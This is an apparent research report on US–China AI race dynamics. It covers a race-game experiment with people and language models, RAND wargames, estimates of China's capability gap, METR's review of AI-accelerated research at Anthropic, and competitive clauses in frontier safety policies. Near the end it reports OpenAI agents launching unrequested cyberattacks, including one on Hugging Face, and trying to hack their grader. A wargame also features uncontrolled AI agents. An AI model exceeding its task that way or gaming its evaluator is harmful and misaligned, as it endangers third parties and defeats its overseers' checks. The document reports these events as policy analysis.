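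Choosing Unsafe was also not always a failure to coordinate. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 if it is 60% and 6.8 if it is 90%. At 10%, both players could expect more from racing together than from holding back together, which Oye calls deadlock. Only the groups with a maximum risk of 60% or 90% faced a dilemma.

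People reacted to the risk much less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population in which players imitate strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model and found that with its main settings it predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model came close to the real players only when it included a lot of random behaviour and earnings had little influence on which strategies spread. The people in the experiment did not switch from racing to pacing once the danger passed some calculated threshold, so forecasters should be cautious about assuming that rivals will.

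The rival's last move did seem to matter. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make it look as though the players were copying each other. In a second analysis that allowed for this, the figure dropped to 1.3 times and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

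The paper's title overstates the evidence for another finding, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only in one version of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

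Several of the theoretical models predict that players tend to take risks when behind, but the rules make this effect hard to measure. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders are disproportionately people who like choosing Unsafe. Winners chose it 16 percentage points more often than losers for the same reason. The predicted tendency could therefore exist and still barely show up in the data.

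Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns, copying and falling behind, only after their original predictions had failed. Researchers who search a large dataset for patterns will find some by chance, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with these two patterns as the predictions.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People did so 56% of the time and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round, and the models' figures come from ten races at each level of risk.

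| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was even more extreme, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

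People also varied much more than any model did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves, and it found eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven. Every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

This variety matters to a forecast even when the average is right. Suppose half of all players always choose Safe and half always choose Unsafe. If they meet at random, a quarter of the pairs will finish a five-round race with no Unsafe choices. If every player instead chooses by coin toss each round, the average is still 50%, but only about one race in a thousand will have no Unsafe choices. A forecaster who simulated rivals with the second kind of player would conclude that mutual restraint hardly ever happens.

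GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% is close to the human 56%, but the model arrives at it differently. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each next move from the state of the race, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A model that responds so little to its rival would be a poor guide to how a rival would respond to an American slowdown.

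Two copies of Claude Opus 5 playing against each other made the same moves because they reacted to the same level of risk in the same way, without either one following the other. This made the model seem at first to copy its rival about as much as people do. Anyone who simulates the United States and China with two copies of one model could similarly mistake matching moves for cooperation.

A forecaster would probably also tell the model whom to play, for instance a cautious official or an aggressive executive. Changing this description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the share stayed between 49% and 62% across groups with different measured attitudes to risk. If a forecaster describes a simulated Chinese leader as a gambler and the leader then races, the result mostly reflects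 that description.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Retelling the game as a different story with the same rules raised its share of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. Larger models may well do better, but the study does not show whether they do.

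Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually mean less safety. These results neither support nor contradict that prediction, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of AI model, risk and number of companies had only ten races.

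In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did fit the title of the human experiment, choosing Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). When Pham and colleagues described it as risk-loving, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. They suspect the reversal comes from the same problem as in the human data, which is that a company that often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in the lead.

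*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which reports on language models playing out nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games, while history would take decades to provide as much data. But it too found systematic differences between models. A forecaster simulating a US–China race might predict a reckless race with a Gemini model and restraint with GPT-5-nano. Running thousands of games with a single model would make either result look precise without making it more accurate. Having a range of models play each other, and checking the results against human players, would at least show how much depends on the choice of model.

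The differences between models matter more directly if governments take advice from AI systems in a real crisis. Forecasters are then partly trying to predict what a particular model would do in a race, whether or not people would do the same.

### Experts around a table

Role-playing exercises drop the fixed payoffs and let people argue. The best-known one about AI is "Intelligence Rising", in which players explore possible futures for the technology. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. They repeatedly saw that races between players were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries, and that AI capabilities could change quickly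 and drastically.

These are the facilitators' judgements from 2024, not the results of a controlled test. Nobody ran half the games with a way to verify a treaty and half without. People who have watched dozens of games will notice things that an experiment would miss, but they may also best remember the games that confirmed what they already thought. The organisers also write the rules, and fast AI progress may have recurred in the games because they considered it plausible and built it in. Its recurrence therefore isn't independent evidence that progress will be fast.

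RAND has since run a series of shorter exercises, in most of which the players act as advisers to the American president. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), each lasts two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. A facilitator takes them through a crisis in two stages while note-takers record the discussion.

The exercise closest to an AI race is "Two Moonshots", which had been run six times when Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) described it in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

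The players disagreed about what to do, depending on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures.

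The players also realised that they could not tell whether the technical claims were true. They had to judge what AI could do to assess both China's 12-month schedule and the company's announcement, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. As in the missile gap, they based their response to a rival on an estimate of its strength that they could not verify.

In Smith and colleagues' exercise, "Robot Insurgency", a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. Over four runs, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. In the second stage, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. An accident with AI could therefore push two governments towards conflict instead of cooperation, at least until they found out what had happened.

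All the players are on the American side, so the exercises cannot show whether China would accept the understanding that some players wanted. They show which beliefs lead people to recommend racing, but not which recommendation a president would follow. RAND uses the exercises only to find out what a government would need to know and prepare before a crisis. It will not judge which policy is best until it has run each scenario many more times.

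### From the game to governments

The prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment was worth £2, whereas a company that loses an AI race may lose its business, and a government may believe it would lose its independence. Higher stakes make people more careful about disaster but also more afraid of losing, so it isn't clear whether real rivals would race more or less than the players did.

Lack of expertise is easier to fix. Players in the experiment had to pass a comprehension test, but most were presumably not used to making decisions of this kind. RAND has managed to recruit people who are. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise about an AI-designed virus, played by 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. However, that exercise was about a pandemic rather than a race, and the consequences for players were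 still imaginary.

The pairs in the experiment could not talk or make a deal. If they could have promised each other to choose Safe, with a penalty for breaking the promise, each player would have had 59 points and no risk. Governments and companies can talk, sign agreements and punish cheating, which suggests they could do better than the players. But each player saw exactly what the other had done after every round, while AI developers can hide a new model for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of delay makes cheating more attractive.

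The players also knew the exact risk, because the instructions stated it. People in RAND's exercises and in real governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. This may explain why players' willingness to take risks made no difference in the experiment, while views about whether advanced AI would escape human control made so much difference in "Two Moonshots".

The experiment's most unrealistic rule is that only the winner can suffer a setback. A player who is slightly behind is completely safe, and when the maximum risk is 90%, the best response to a reckless rival is to stay half a step behind. A real company that lost a race to superintelligence would not be protected from the leader's AI, so it has less reason to stay behind than a player in the experiment.

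Speed doesn't affect when the race ends, either. The computer chooses the end at random, so two reckless players finish no sooner than two careful ones. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about how much risk people take in a race, but not about how much earlier a race would bring advanced AI.

The 56% should therefore not be read as the chance that the United States and China will race. The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to carry over to a real race, since people do the same in many other repeated games. Players copied safe choices too, and were more likely to choose Safe when their rival had just done so. This gives a little support to Kokotajlo's idea that the United States should restrain its own companies first and then invite China to follow. For that to work, China would have to be able to see the restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring,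 commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future versions of the game, which would test whether players who can see and rely on each other's restraint manage to stop racing once they have started.

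## How does rivalry change the speed of AI progress and what outsiders can see?

Rivalry can slow AI developers down as well as speed them up, though forecasters commonly assume that a race brings advanced AI sooner. Researchers can't test this assumption directly because they can't observe how the past ten years would have gone with one developer instead of many.

### What rivalry adds

Rivalry's largest effect is probably on investment. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and all AI investment at $581.7 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Much of this money would have been invested without rivalry, because AI products sell. But a company that expects the leader to win most of the customers has a reason to build its data centres now instead of in three years. Nobody has measured how much of the total is due to rivalry,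 so a forecaster who models AI progress without it has to guess how much spending to remove.

Government backing has probably mattered less to the most advanced models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Some of the big chip programmes began years before the US restricted chip exports, so they were not a response to those restrictions. The current "AI+" programme mostly promotes the use of AI across the economy.

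Rivalry may also lead companies to release models sooner. Anthropic expects a close race with China to have this effect and to reduce safety testing. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) guesses that the more thorough testing at American companies could add about a month to their real lead. An early release brings in revenue and gives competitors something to learn from, but it does not by itself make the next model better.

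### What rivalry takes away

Rivals duplicate each other's work. According to scaling01, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta are each working on a model of about ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Suppose rivalry doubles total spending on AI but splits it equally among four companies that share nothing. Each company then has half the computing power that a single project would have had without the race. Higher total spending therefore does not guarantee that the leading company will progress faster, although four companies may find a good idea sooner because they try different things.

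Secrecy makes the duplication worse. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its secrecy is slowing those developers down. Kokotajlo wants developers to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and expects this to let other companies and countries catch up (Rodriguez and Cox summarise the interview). This openness would help the followers most, so it might not change when the leader builds superintelligence.

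American export controls slow Chinese developers, but the date of the first superintelligence depends on whichever developer is in front. The chips that China cannot buy are available to American companies instead, so the controls might bring the first superintelligence slightly forward while delaying China's.

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would probably delay AI more than any other effect of rivalry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, but American companies also get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan. Forecasts that extend recent trends leave out this risk.

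Rivalry probably speeds up the leading AI companies over the next year or two, because they have already raised and spent the money and no war has disrupted their work. Over a decade, its net effect on their speed is much less clear.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months. The AI Index found that the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, saw a wider but shrinking gap in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported a new low in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI and the China analyst Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* from November, both measure the gap in months and find a larger one.

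| Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Wang, for the Hoover Institution | November 2026 | 6–9 months |

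The percentages compare scores, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. Even scaling01's two estimates for Kimi K3, made in the same week, differ by a factor of more than three. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong. If the trends on that index continue, China would overtake the United States in late 2027.

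The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply results improve around that point. A statistical program finds the values that best reproduce all the known results, so nobody picks the weights by hand. On this index, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old, and the trends never cross.

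Those figures measure how long ago the best American model was only as good as China's best is now. Forecasting how long an American lead will last requires an estimate of how long China will take to match America's best model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April, scaling01 estimates eleven months based on the overall Chinese trend and almost nine based on the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies. China would then match it between late December 2026 and March 2027.

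The same gap in months also means a larger difference in ability when the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best public models had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate a four-month gap equals a little under five points. If American progress doubles in speed and the gap stays at four months, the difference grows to more than nine points. Reports that China was keeping pace could then be true even though the difference in ability had doubled.

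Whoever runs the tests can also influence the result. In the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a commenter considered why DeepSeek did worse in a US government evaluation than on public benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, which would make hidden tests fairer. But outsiders cannot run hidden tests themselves, and the commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion. The latest estimates still tend towards a wider gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

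### China's computing power

Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The AI Futures Project put China's share at 12% of the world total and still thought that reasonable in August, though it admitted it had little idea. The two estimates are compatible, since China would have about 11% if the United States had three quarters of the world's capacity.

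China's share of chip production is much smaller. Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei, which projects that the combined processing performance of all the chips Huawei makes will be 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have more computing power than this suggests because they also use foreign chips, some of which are smuggled. Epoch AI estimated from trade data that smugglers had moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the export controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Estimates of Chinese computing power therefore depend on whether they include chips used this way.

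Anthropic's own figures show how rough these estimates are. In December 2025, Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American production was probably about 100 times larger (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Multiplying the two gives an American advantage of 400 to 1, whereas putting Huawei at 4% of Nvidia gives 25 to 1. The figures cover different companies and years, but that hardly explains a sixteenfold difference.

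### Competitor or follower?

People who see China as a close competitor point to its results. DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American companies buy performance with expensive chips, while Chinese companies rely more on efficiency. China also has plenty of engineers and electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024.

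Kokotajlo thinks China mostly follows the United States. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Followers also watch the leader to learn which ideas work. According to scaling01, Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American models' scores since roughly August–October 2025, despite China's shortage of chips. Distillation would explain that, but so would luck or a focus on the skills the index tests.

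Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and the main accuser competes with the companies it accuses. The record gives some support to the view that China relies on copying American models. By Epoch's measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and a country that develops AI independently should sometimes be first. But a country with a seventh of the computing power might always come second without copying anybody.

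The dispute over how much Chinese developers' speed depends on following American ones matters most if the United States slows down first. Suppose American developers stop completely when Chinese developers are six months behind. On either view, the Chinese can continue at their usual speed for the first six months, because they are still catching up to where the Americans stopped. The views differ only about what happens after that. Two years after the stop, fully independent Chinese developers would be 18 months past that point. If half their speed had come from following, they would be nine months past it, and if all of it had, they would have got no further. The American government would therefore find out which view was right only after losing its lead.

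American policy may also be changing how much Chinese AI progress depends on American progress. If the crackdown on distillation succeeds, Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own research. They will probably fall further behind, but a later American slowdown would then slow them less.

### How AI 2027 did on pace and on China

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since its publication 16 months earlier. The group judged that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% of that pace, the world in August 2026 would have been about where the scenario was in April 2026.

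The scenario was also close on China's technology. It put Chinese models about six months behind, and the group estimated in August that they were at least four months behind. The group saw no sign of the merger of Chinese AI projects that the scenario places in mid-2026, though it added that its members were not China experts. If Chinese politics moved at the same 75% of the predicted pace, the merger would not be due until late 2026, so August was a little early to call the prediction wrong. But there is no particular reason to expect politics to move at the same pace as technology.

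In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI efforts because it is falling behind. AI has advanced at nearly the predicted pace without such a merger, which suggests that competition between companies is enough to keep progress fast. Forecasters who expect US-China relations to improve should therefore not assume that this will slow AI down.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The *2028* paper, from May 2026, forecasts two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls, stops distillation and promotes its AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China matches that year's breakthroughs only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open or the United States loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by putting AI to use faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

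Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028 in both scenarios, so the controls affect who leads but not when the technology arrives. Neither scenario includes a joint slowdown. Safety talks with China appear mainly as something a large American lead would make easier.

The paper gives no probabilities. It links two separate questions, whether the United States tightens its controls and whether China falls behind, which together have four possible outcomes.

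| | China far behind in 2028 | China close behind in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls tightened | Anthropic's first scenario | China finds more efficient methods or makes better chips |
| Controls not tightened | AI speeds up American research so much that China cannot keep up | Anthropic's second scenario |

Anthropic does address the top right-hand outcome, arguing that efficient methods are no substitute for chips because finding them takes many experiments, which need chips. Chinese executives name the chip shortage as their main constraint, which is good evidence because it is embarrassing for them to admit. But the gap in benchmark scores shrank in the first half of 2026 with the controls in force. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation. There is solid evidence of evasion, including a criminal case over $2.5 billion of servers, but the argument is hard to refute because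 either result can be used to support it. A wide gap can be taken to show that the controls work, and a narrow one that they need tightening.

One of the paper's arguments for a big lead is that a close race with China discourages caution. But in the first scenario, the few leading companies are all American and still compete with each other. A company that is two years ahead of China but only one month ahead of an American competitor has little more freedom to slow down than it would in a close race with China.

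Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Tighter controls and a ban on distillation would hurt its cheapest competitors, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. In the Senate testimony, Chhabra had already asked the government to block sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The company has also given up some revenue by refusing to serve any business with majority Chinese ownership, so profit is probably not its only motive. Still, its financial interest is a reason to check its figures against other people's. Wang's estimate supports its figures on computing power, since it also shows a large American lead, but there is little evidence to check its figures on distillation against.

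### What METR saw inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

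The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On this index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Most of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could differ.

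Readers have to take the rest largely on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. Readers might not have reached a firm conclusion even with all the evidence, because much of what was hidden had several plausible interpretations.

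Trying to use the estimate shows how much this leaves open. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress is now twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If methods supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, and only they have sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays the same, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up in methods.

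The table applies the same reasoning to the whole public range, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The range runs from AI being a helpful tool to researchers doing more than two weeks' work in a day. METR's hidden evidence presumably narrows this range, but outside forecasters cannot use it.

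### Forecasting from public models

Most forecasters use public models, which are older than the best ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, in June, about fifteen weeks after the staff did.

A constant delay between building a model and releasing it does little harm to forecasts, because the public trend is late but has the right slope. A changing delay does more harm because it distorts the slope. If a company releases its models after one month at the start of a year and after four months at the end, outsiders see only nine months of progress in those twelve, so the company appears to be moving at 75% of its real speed. Frontier companies may have reasons to wait longer as their models become more dangerous, and scaling01 suspects that they are already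 holding back their best ones. If so, forecasts based on public models will underestimate the pace of progress just when it is fastest, and China will look closer to the frontier than it is. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models to themselves, which would make China look further behind than it is.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains, for example, that someone who saw only the public models in the METR assessment could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. The internal models made that hard to believe, although they raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster who sees a single jump expects a year's worth of progress in the next year, while one who sees a lasting change expects two years' worth. In August, the AI Futures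 Project found that AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*. Three months later, Mowshowitz described the acceleration as several months ahead of it.

Company reports do not fully make up for the missing models. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was not false, but it gave forecasters no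 indication of how close the figure was to two.

AI companies also can't see their rivals' unreleased models. If two equally advanced companies each held their models back for three months, each would seem to itself to be three months ahead. They can correct for this, but only roughly, because neither knows how long the other waits. The delay before release makes it tempting to cheat on a pacing agreement, and it also makes it hard for anyone to know who is leading.

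## How does competition shape companies' safety decisions?

Frontier AI companies publish safety policies listing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The policies are voluntary, and some of the precautions apply only if rivals take similar ones. In 2026, several of these companies also began publicly discussing how they might slow down together.

### Rivals in the safety policies

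Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up that promise for the most dangerous future models. Anthropic (2026) explained that its test results were no longer clear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

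Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list alone. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. (ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) lists a later text of the policy, dated 14 August.)

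An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated AI research. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Its promised next steps therefore depend largely on what it believes about its rivals.

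| | All close rivals have strong safeguards | At least one close rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained | (no close rivals, so the same promise applies) |
| **Rivals are close** | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs | No promise to delay |

The bottom right-hand case is a race between companies. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it does not promise to. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve, and it must publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to alert the public.

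The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower a safeguard if it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies may have revised these clauses since.

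The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it confirms that another developer was careless, while Anthropic is free to continue until it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI was ambivalent about Anthropic's change. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that nobody would keep. The old promise may also have been weaker than it seemed, since Anthropic dropped it before keeping it became a serious burden.

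### A forecast inside a safety rule

To apply its policy, Anthropic has to forecast whether a competitor will "soon" develop a highly capable model, so the number of competitors matters. Suppose the company treats 90% confidence that nobody else is close as clear evidence. If it has one rival with a 5% chance of getting there soon, Anthropic is 95% confident and has to delay. If it has four such rivals whose chances are independent, its confidence falls to 81% and it no longer has to delay, even though each rival's chance is still only 5%.

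Faster progress has the same effect. When forecasters move their dates earlier, as they did in November, rivals also become more likely to reach the threshold soon. The promise that applies to a clear leader is therefore least likely to bind when AI is advancing fastest.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Two equally advanced companies might both follow Anthropic's rule and have good safeguards, but be unable to see each other's. Neither would have the strong evidence about the other that the rule requires before it binds them, so both would be free to continue, and each could then cite the other as a reason. Under OpenAI's rule, both would keep their safeguards because neither could confirm that the other had dropped its own. Two companies in a stag hunt could therefore reach different equilibria depending only on what their rules require them to confirm about each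 other.

A company that forecasts how close its rivals are has an interest in the result, because believing that a rival is close allows it to continue development. Outside review partly addresses this conflict of interest. Anthropic must have an outside expert review its risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer would see Anthropic's comparison with its competitors, but would probably know no more about the competitors than Anthropic does.

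### The July letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everybody down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. One early version had 1,171 signatures, which grew to 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

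Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably made it easier to sign. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

Dario Amodei had not called for a slowdown at that point either. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating AI models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous releases. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but did not want to call for them prematurely.

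Three months later he did call for one, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

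He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous systems from the models of 2023, which were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

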